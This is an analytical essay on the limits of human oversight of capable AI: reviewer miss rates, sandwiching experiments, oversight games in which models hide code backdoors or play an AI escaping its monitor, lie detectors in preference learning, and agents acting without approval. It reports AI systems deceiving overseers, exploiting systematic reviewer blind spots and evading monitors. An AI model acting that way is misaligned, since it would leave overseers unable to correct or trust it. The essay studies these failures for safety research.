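The share of approved work that is wrong has fallen by more than half, which benefits anyone who uses it, but the low error rate is almost entirely due to the model. Without review, 5% of its outputs would be wrong. Reviewers now reduce the error rate by about a tenth, whereas they used to halve it, and they reject 95 good outputs for every 10 bad ones they stop.

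The verdicts now provide almost no information about which outputs are wrong. In information-theoretic terms, a verdict used to remove about 21% of the uncertainty over whether an output was wrong, and now it removes about 1%. If a company trained the model on these rejections, nine in ten of them would penalise a correct output. Part of this decline comes from errors being rarer. Even if the reviewers still caught 60% of the errors, only 30 of 125 rejections (24%) would be justified.

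The number of undetected errors per 1,000 outputs is 1,000 × e × m, where m is the miss rate. It rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls:

m_new / m_old > e_old / e_new

In the example, the error rate e falls to a quarter of its old value and the miss rate m only doubles, from 40% to 80%, so undetected errors halve. They couldn't have risen, because m would have had to more than quadruple, and from 40% it can grow at most 2.5-fold. The miss rate has more room to grow when reviewers start out catching most errors. The programmers who tested short programs missed only 2% of the bugs, so if the error rate fell to a quarter, undetected bugs would still become more common once the programmers missed more than 8%.

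The condition assumes that the number of outputs stays the same. If the stronger model produces ten times as many and the rates stay as in the table, reviewers will approve 400 wrong outputs instead of 80. They would also need ten times as many hours to check each output as carefully. If people give the stronger model harder tasks, on which it still errs 20% of the time, and reviewers catch 20% of those errors, they will approve 160 wrong outputs per 1,000, and the residual error will be 18%.

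### Can sandwiching stand in for superhuman systems?

Everything then depends on m for a model that knows more than its reviewers, which sandwiching experiments try to measure. Bowman and colleagues ran the first one in 2022, using a 52-billion-parameter model far weaker than today's. Two groups of five people answered four-option questions, 100 with the model's help and another 100 without. One group answered exam questions from high school to professional level. The other answered questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes for each, too little time to read the story.

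| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The 2026 reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* offers an explanation for the gains on the exam questions that makes them less encouraging for oversight. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This suggests that people answered the questions they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. But it's only a correlation, and hard questions would lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people used. The story questions showed no such pattern.

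The published averages fit this explanation surprisingly well. If people scored 57% alone by knowing some answers and guessing the others, they knew about 43%. Suppose they deferred to the model on the remaining 57% of questions and it was right on 57% of those, its accuracy when simply asked for an answer. They would then score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

which is what people with the model actually scored. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, about five points too low, so people there may have done some real checking. Several said they had asked the model for quotations and looked them up in the story. The calculation assumes that people recognise what they know and that the model does equally well on questions they don't know, so the close match may be partly luck.

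Someone who follows this strategy catches the model's errors only on questions they could have answered without the model. That was useful when the model was wrong on 43% of the questions. If a model were wrong on 5%, with its errors spread evenly across the questions people could and couldn't answer, the strategy would correct about two errors per 100 questions. If all the errors fell on questions people couldn't answer, it would correct none.

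Bowman and colleagues gave six reasons why their result might not extend to stronger systems, and they never argued that it would. One was that they had shown people the right answer after each question, which nobody could do when actually overseeing a superhuman model. They had also left out the best performer in each group, who scored 84% and 89% without help, because a sandwiching experiment needs people who know less than the model. Even when the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% on the stories.

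Even a perfect sandwiching experiment would leave out the errors that matter most for superhuman systems, which are those that every expert would miss. The experiment can reproduce a gap in knowledge between reviewer and model, but it needs an expert or an answer key to score the reviewers, so it can include only errors that somebody is able to recognise. A failure is therefore probably more informative than a success. If people can't oversee a model on material that experts understand, they are unlikely to do better on material that experts don't. But failure isn't decisive either, because professional reviewers with good tools and a week to work might succeed where hired laypeople with five minutes did not.

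Oversight methods also have to be tested against a strong enough baseline, as with debate. *Confirmation bias* reports no known published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy, where a leading model argues for the answer it chooses.

### Oversight games between models

One way to get beyond a single gap in ability is to repeat an experiment with many pairs of overseer and model and look for a trend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with AI models in both roles. They scored the models with the Elo system from chess, in which the chance that an overseer with score E_O beats an opponent with score E_M is

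P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_M − E_O)/400))

In each game, each model received one score for overseeing and another for evading oversight. Equal scores give an even chance of winning, and an overseer 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. The researchers compared these scores with each model's general ability, based on votes from the comparison site Arena.

In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer among them. Debate works as described earlier, but with an AI judge. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects the program. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, a second plays its monitor, and a third decides what happens.

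| Game | As general ability rises, skill at overseeing | As general ability rises, skill at evading | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hardly rises | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely better than a coin toss. All the estimates are for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and the chain succeeds only if oversight works at every step. Engels and colleagues calculated the estimates from the fitted trends, using the best number of steps for each game, rather than from games in which an overseer directly faced an opponent 400 points stronger.

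For human reviewers, how much models improve at evading oversight matters more than how much they improve at overseeing, because people don't become more able with each generation of models. If two evenly matched players compete and the opponent's score then rises by 200 points while the overseer's stays the same, the overseer goes from winning half the time to winning 24% of the time. Against stronger opponents, a fixed overseer would win less often in Mafia and Backdoor Code but not in Debate, where two equally strong debaters largely cancel each other out. It would also do no worse in Wargames, but the estimated success rate there was already low.

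In Backdoor Code, stronger models did better mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. Once a flaw worked, a stronger model was no more likely to get it past the inspector. So this experiment doesn't support the idea that stronger models hide flaws better. It may have little bearing on real sabotage, though, because the flaws had to get past only automated tests and an AI inspector, and many would have been obvious to a person.

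Games between models also leave out most of what made people miss errors in the earlier experiments. An AI inspector doesn't get tired, and it hasn't spent months watching the system get things right. In Mafia, there is always a killer to find, whereas someone reviewing a reliable system has little reason to expect trouble. The opponents were instructed to deceive but had not trained against the overseer. The measure of general ability, people's votes on Arena, also becomes less reliable for the strongest models if people can't recognise the better answer.

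### Is checking easier than producing?

If checking is much easier than producing, reviewers could still keep up with a more capable model. The argument is clearest for mathematical proofs. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) attributes to David Hilbert the definition of a formal proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A reader can check the proof by going down the list once, but finding it may require searching an enormous number of lists. If there were ten plausible choices at each of 20 steps, there would be 10²⁰ possible proofs to try, but checking the right one would take only 20 steps.

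Jan Leike's case for optimism extends this to ordinary work such as research papers. One objection is that a proof contains everything the checker needs, and most work does not. Tests can reveal a bug in a program, for example, but no number of them can show that it has none. It can therefore be easy to confirm a flaw that somebody has pointed out, but a reviewer who approves an output has to judge that it has no flaws, which may be as hard as doing the work well in the first place.

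Another objection is that Leike's figures for scientific review compare people of similar ability. If reviewing takes 12 hours for every 1,000 hours of writing, one reviewer can keep up with 83 authors. A system that did the work of 8,300 authors would need 100 reviewers, which a large company could afford. But hiring more reviewers would not help if they lacked the ability to judge the system's work.

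The best reply to these objections is that a more capable model can also make its work easier to check. It can supply tests, quotations or a formal proof along with its answer, so m need not rise with its ability. The Backdoor Code game also favors the checker somewhat, because hiding a working flaw was so difficult that even the strongest models barely exceeded 50% against the weakest inspectors. But that game used single short programs, and a much harder test has come from mathematics.

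### Proofs that a machine can check

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by a Claude model that settles the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space, called a Hilbert space, must map some smaller part of that space into itself. The proof shows that some do not. It is only five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026), so experts can read it, and Anthropic's researchers did. The proof also has a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt that version in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026). Three separate checking programs accepted it, and the audit confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

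The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, is too long for anyone to check by reading. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found it with Claude and announced it on 20 November. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that he released a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper. Reading the code at ten seconds a line would take about 24 working years. One program checked it in 28 minutes and another in about three, according to a Chinese news report, *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证* (新智元, 2026). Within about a day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified the result. On 25 November, *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that there was still no complete explanation that a person could follow.

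People can now be sure that an AI's work is correct even though none of them could have done it and nobody yet fully understands it. In this case, the miss rate did not rise with the model's ability. The checker's results don't depend on how convincing the argument sounds or how often the model has been right before, and the checker doesn't become less reliable over 17 million lines.

Work without such a check looks much more like the earlier experiments. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one invalidated it and two others that relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 more. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) consider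 this normal for frontier mathematics. The catch rate is unknown because nobody knows how many errors the remaining manuscripts contain.

The volume of AI-generated results can overwhelm reviewers. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took, on average, computing time equal to about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, probably less time than a specialist would need to check a long paper properly. Some results also build on others. One 62-page paper relied on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed at the time.

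Without a formal proof, mathematicians check an argument by reading it and by asking other models about it. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking two or three other models what is wrong with a promising argument, then reading it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but doesn't treat their agreement as conclusive, because the models' errors aren't independent. At least one mathematician has held back a result because the proof assistant Lean hadn't yet verified it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

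### What people still have to check

When Lean checks a proof, people need to check the statement being proved instead of the proof itself. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard sets out four questions to ask before trusting an AI-written formal proof: whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, whether the code runs, whether it hides a changed definition or an extra axiom, and whether Lean itself has a bug. Developers had found such a bug and fixed it within hours. Checking the Riemann proof with several independently written programs made it much less likely that another bug had let a mistake through.

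The first question is the hardest to hand over to a machine. Buzzard gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but accidentally allow zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake, because Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement. But they could miss a mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem, and Lean would then correctly certify a proof of the wrong statement. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

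How much people have to read varies widely. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Lean's standard library, where many experts had examined it. An earlier OpenAI result about the Riemann zeta function has a 199-page paper and a nine-line formal statement. But when the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, the statement alone depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones.

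A reviewer may need the developer's help even to run the check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could test the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Formal checking can also work for a program if somebody can state exactly what the program should do. It is much harder to apply to work that depends on human judgment, such as medical advice, a legal opinion or a plan for making AI safe, because nobody has a formal statement of what would make that work good. A stronger model could help write the missing statements, but people would have to check those too, and no later check would catch an error they missed.

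## Whether the findings support or undercut alignment through human oversight

Aligning an AI system means getting it to behave as people intend, and many plans for this depend on people judging what the system does. The case against these plans has four premises:

1. They need verdicts that separate good behaviour from bad.
2. Human verdicts fail on errors that look right.
3. Training on approval, and choosing between models by approval, favours those errors.
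4. The more capable a model is, the more of its errors look right.

If all four premises are true, people's verdicts are least informative about the systems they most need to control. The evidence for the premises is uneven. The experiments on checking, trust and persuasion support the second one well. The third follows from the mathematics of RLHF and fits the experiments with AI judges, but the main experiment with human evaluators had a flawed training setup. The fourth is mostly an inference, since no published study appears to have tracked how often people catch errors across generations of models. Defenders of human oversight also have a reply to each premise.

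### Noisy verdicts can still train a model

The first premise is too strong if it means that verdicts have to be accurate. A model learns from many thousands of verdicts, and mistakes that point in no particular direction tend to cancel out. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect checkers, gives a formula for this. In a common form of reinforcement learning, random errors multiply the training signal by

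J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false alarm rate

which equals the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. The reviewers in the earlier worked example caught 60% of errors and rejected 10% of correct outputs, so J is 0.5. The signal is half as strong as a perfect checker's, but it still points the right way. When the same reviewers faced a stronger model and caught only 20% of its errors, J fell to 0.1. Developers would then need roughly 25 times as many verdicts to get an equally clear signal. If J is zero, the verdicts teach the model nothing about correctness, and if it is negative, they reward wrong answers.

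Reward models also tolerate random noise in their training ratings. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), they picked the better of two answers 80% of the time when a quarter of the ratings were randomised, 76% with half and 53% with all of them, where guessing would score 50%. This favours the defenders, provided that reviewers' mistakes are random too. Even then, factors other than J may matter. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) cites work in which an imbalance between false acceptances and false alarms made a model's answers collapse into a few repeated types.

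*Checking the Checkers* calls an error random if it depends on nothing about the question or answer except whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one.

Suppose two reviewers each approve 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J, the gap between those two rates, is 0.6 for both. The first reviewer makes random mistakes. The second approves the 30% of wrong answers that cite an official-looking report and rejects the rest. The first reviewer will keep rejecting 70% of wrong answers whatever the model does. But if the model learns to cite a report every time, the second reviewer will approve all its wrong answers and 90% of its correct ones. The second reviewer's J will then fall to −0.1, even though the reviewer's habits haven't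 changed.

### Ten reviewers with one blind spot

The same distinction determines whether extra reviewers help. Suppose ten people each catch 20% of errors, and one objection is enough to reject an output. If their misses are independent, together they catch

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

If ten reviewers all share one blind spot, they catch the same 20% of errors, so ten reviews are no better than one. Most groups probably fall somewhere between this and full independence. For example, if half the errors are invisible to everyone and each reviewer has a 40% chance of catching each of the rest, individual reviewers still catch 20%, but the group can never catch more than half. We can't tell which of these situations applies from a single reviewer's catch rate. Adding reviewers also increases false rejections. If each one independently rejects 5% of correct outputs, ten of them will together reject about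 40%.

Real reviewers' errors are far from independent. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, combining several people's verdicts raised accuracy only from 75% to 81%. Five people would have reached about 90% if every sentence had been equally hard and their errors independent. Voting helped, but the result favours the critics because people were often wrong about the same sentences.

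Working conditions might also push reviewers' mistakes in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could change what raters prefer. If it changed most raters' preferences in the same way, averaging their ratings would preserve the bias, even if the raters never influenced each other. They propose to test this hypothesis, but the effect has not yet been measured.

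### Smaller questions and mechanical checks

People may not need to recognise a subtle error in a long piece of work if they can answer smaller questions about its parts. Someone who can't judge a whole research report may still be able to tell whether a quotation supports a sentence. This reply to the second premise has some support from earlier experiments, in which quotations helped fact-checkers, and debate helped judges when it supplied facts they lacked.

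Some of the smaller questions are still hard. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another, which experts may disagree about. Someone also has to combine the answers. If a conclusion depends on ten judgments and people get each one right 95% of the time, independently, they will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Repeating the judgments would reduce random mistakes but not systematic ones. Splitting a task therefore helps most when people can judge every part almost perfectly.

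Mechanical checks counter the third premise, because training can't exploit reviewers' blind spots if their opinions don't affect the reward. The proof checkers described earlier show how well this can work. But an incomplete check has blind spots too. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training produced programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Mechanical checks work for mathematics and fully specified code, but they help little with medical advice or a safety plan.

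### Whether good behaviour carries over

The fourth premise matters less if people don't have to judge the hardest work. Developers could train a model on tasks that people can check and rely on its honesty and care carrying over to tasks that people can't.

But the reward-seeking described earlier may carry over instead of good behaviour. It grew during the o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, which favours the critics, although a single run without safety training doesn't rule out good behaviour carrying over.

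Current models do well at some tasks without a fixed right answer, such as writing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* attributes this mostly to feedback on similar tasks that people can judge reliably. It also points out that developers can't directly measure whether good behaviour has carried over to a task if they can't evaluate the work. They would have to predict it from results on easier tasks, and nobody yet has a theory of generalisation good enough to tell when those predictions would be right.

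### What different uses require

How much these replies help depends on what people use the verdict for.

| Use | What it requires | Effect of random misses | Effect of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings for training | Verdicts that favour good answers on average | Slower learning | The model learns the flaw |
| Approval of an agent's action | A correct verdict before the action takes effect | Some harmful actions go ahead | The same harmful action can go ahead every time |
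| Review of alignment research | A correct overall conclusion about safety | Some wrong results, which other studies may expose | Many studies support the same wrong conclusion |

### Sending suspicious answers to better reviewers

Developers need far more ratings for training than experts can supply. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested a way to save experts for the answers most likely to fool ordinary reviewers. The researchers trained a lie detector on a model's internal activity, using answers labelled as truthful or deceptive. They sent flagged answers to a costly reviewer who usually preferred the truth, and the rest to a cheap reviewer who could be fooled. They then trained a reward model on both reviewers' verdicts, as in ordinary RLHF.

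The reviewers were simulated, and the cheap one was built to prefer a lie that the detector had missed to a truthful answer 73% of the time. A lie that the detector flagged beat a truthful answer only 12% of the time. With the detector set to flag 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected lies made up 34% of the answers from a trained model with 1 billion parameters and 14% of the answers from one with 405 billion.

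Oversight worked better on larger models, which favours the defenders of alignment through human oversight. With accurate lie detectors, the larger models told fewer undetected lies after reinforcement learning than before it. But the method needs a good detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), which introduced the method, found that models lied more when the detector used in their training missed more lies.

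The improvement might not hold for a more capable model that started out more deceptive. When the detector caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models learned the cheap reviewer's preference for undetected lies more accurately, as the critics would expect. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, this was offset because larger models lied less before reinforcement learning began. The 14% rate is still about one answer in seven. The detector was set to catch 99% of the lies written in advance for the dataset, which doesn't mean it caught 99% of the trained models' own lies.

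FAR.AI mainly warns about lie detectors trained on the wrong kind of data. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a detector set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest answers from Llama models and 1.9% from Qwen models when trained on similar data. Detectors trained on other datasets wrongly flagged 4% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. At these higher rates, costly reviewers would have to read so many honest answers that the method would save little. A cheaper version, which rejects flagged answers without further review, did about as well as the original when false alarms were rare.

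The experiment was also simpler than real training. Every comparison paired a truthful answer with a deceptive one, and the conversation always contained enough information to expose the lie. The researchers ran few experiments at the largest model size and tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A lie detector would probably miss an honest mistake, because the model believes what it is saying. The method could therefore help with deception but not with errors that people and models share.

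### Approving what agents do

Training can average over many human judgments, but a person approving an agent's action has to be right about that action. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and most ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people supervise an AI agent that writes code. The 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the checks provided, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed a problem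 when a check failed and a comment pointed it out.

Participants could run the code on their own examples, but many made only generic checks. The programmers in the study by Recchia and colleagues, who did far better, had to back each verdict with test cases. This suggests that giving reviewers the means to test is not enough unless they are required to use them, although the tasks and people also differed. Skill also mattered, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

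It is unclear whether supervisors learn from failures. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, which supports the case for human oversight. But a visible failure during the session didn't make them better overall at finding later hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the hidden defect came immediately after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, but it fits the earlier findings on trust in reliable systems.

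Even a useful catch rate can leave a lot of risk when an agent acts often. Suppose one action in 1,000 is seriously harmful and reviewers catch 39% of those. Over 1,000 actions, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is 46%, compared with 63% without review.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing agents also makes people worse at it. People who face constant requests for approval stop reading them closely, and people who hand over their work lose the skills they need to check it. If developers then treat approvals as signs of success in training, they reward agents for plans that a tired person will accept. Random lapses could become a systematic weakness that agents learn to exploit. The paper answers the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by noting that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks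 for permission in the middle of a plan. Some of the paper's evidence comes from self-reports and early studies, so it is uncertain how much skill people lose and how lasting the loss is.

Sometimes people have no chance to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which an agent completed a consequential action without pausing for approval. In another case, nobody noticed that an agent from Lovable, a company whose AI builds software, had written an access check that reversed who was admitted and who was blocked. More than 170 applications shipped with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, point out that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done. They warn that users may be blamed for failures they had no real means of preventing.

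Supervision can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that human oversight helped agents operating websites avoid manipulative designs, such as hidden extra purchases. But the supervisors concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and became less aware of such designs themselves.

The best reply to the critics is that a company can reduce the harm from missed errors even if reviewers catch no more of them. It can limit what an agent may do so that most mistakes are easy to undo, and save people's attention for the few actions that are hard to undo. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this, along with rotating reviewers, requiring an explicit check before consequential actions, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. It reports no trial of these measures together. The evidence so far supports human approval as one safeguard among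 several, but not as the main protection against a capable agent.

### Reviewing alignment research

Some developers hope to use AI agents to do the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. People would review the results and decide whether the evidence showed that the new system was safe enough to use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how this could fail even if no agent tried to sabotage the research. The work could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents noticed, leading people to wrongly conclude that the new system was safe.

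Alignment research is vulnerable to such errors because researchers can't safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies. Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an agent saves a test for hidden goals as "scheming_test.py", a name that could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

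Combining the evidence may be harder still. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain kind of test and an unsafe one passes a third of the time. If a new model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, ten independent passes reduce the chance that it is unsafe to about 1 in 59,000. But suppose all ten tests rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and any model would pass if it were false. The chance that the model is unsafe is then about 9%, and more tests of the same kind barely reduce it. Each of the ten tests could be sound when considered alone, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time might find nothing wrong.

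AI agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions, as are human researchers. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) examined a safety incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and found that standard alignment tests didn't measure most of the behaviours involved. Safety researchers hadn't flagged those behaviours as especially concerning either. Running more of the same tests, however carefully, wouldn't have revealed them. This finding favours the critics, but it concerns tests that people designed and doesn't show that AI agents would do worse than human researchers.

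One reply is that science has always contained shared errors and has often corrected them through later work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* accepts this for most fields, but argues that an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. Another reply is that much of the research consists of code and experiments that people can check or repeat. Such checks make individual results more reliable, but they don't show what those results imply about a more capable model.

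The paper gives a strong reason not to treat human approval as sufficient evidence of safety, but it is an argument and doesn't measure how often such errors occur. It also doesn't show that automated research is bound to fail. Reviewers who recognised that they couldn't judge the evidence could refuse to deploy the system.

### The case for keeping people involved

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue for keeping people involved even if AI becomes better than them at most rating tasks. They expect people and AI to keep different weaknesses, so a model that learned to fool one might not fool the other. Their fact-checking study supports this, since combining human and AI verdicts improved the results. But combining them brought almost no improvement on more varied tasks, which favours the critics.

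They also argue that people have to stay involved because human values change and an AI can't determine what people want in a new situation without asking them. This is a good reason for people to set a system's goals but a weaker reason to rely on them to verify its work, because people can know what they want from a medical treatment or a safety plan without being able to tell whether a particular one will provide it.

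Jain and colleagues' remaining concern is that AI judges might one day deceive the people who rely on them. That would make it dangerous to hand all review to AI, but it wouldn't make human review effective. They acknowledge that if AI alone consistently outperformed teams of people and AI, there would be "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops". Their defence of human review therefore depends on people continuing to catch errors that AI misses. Measuring whether people do so requires correct answers, which they expect to become harder to get from experts as AI improves.
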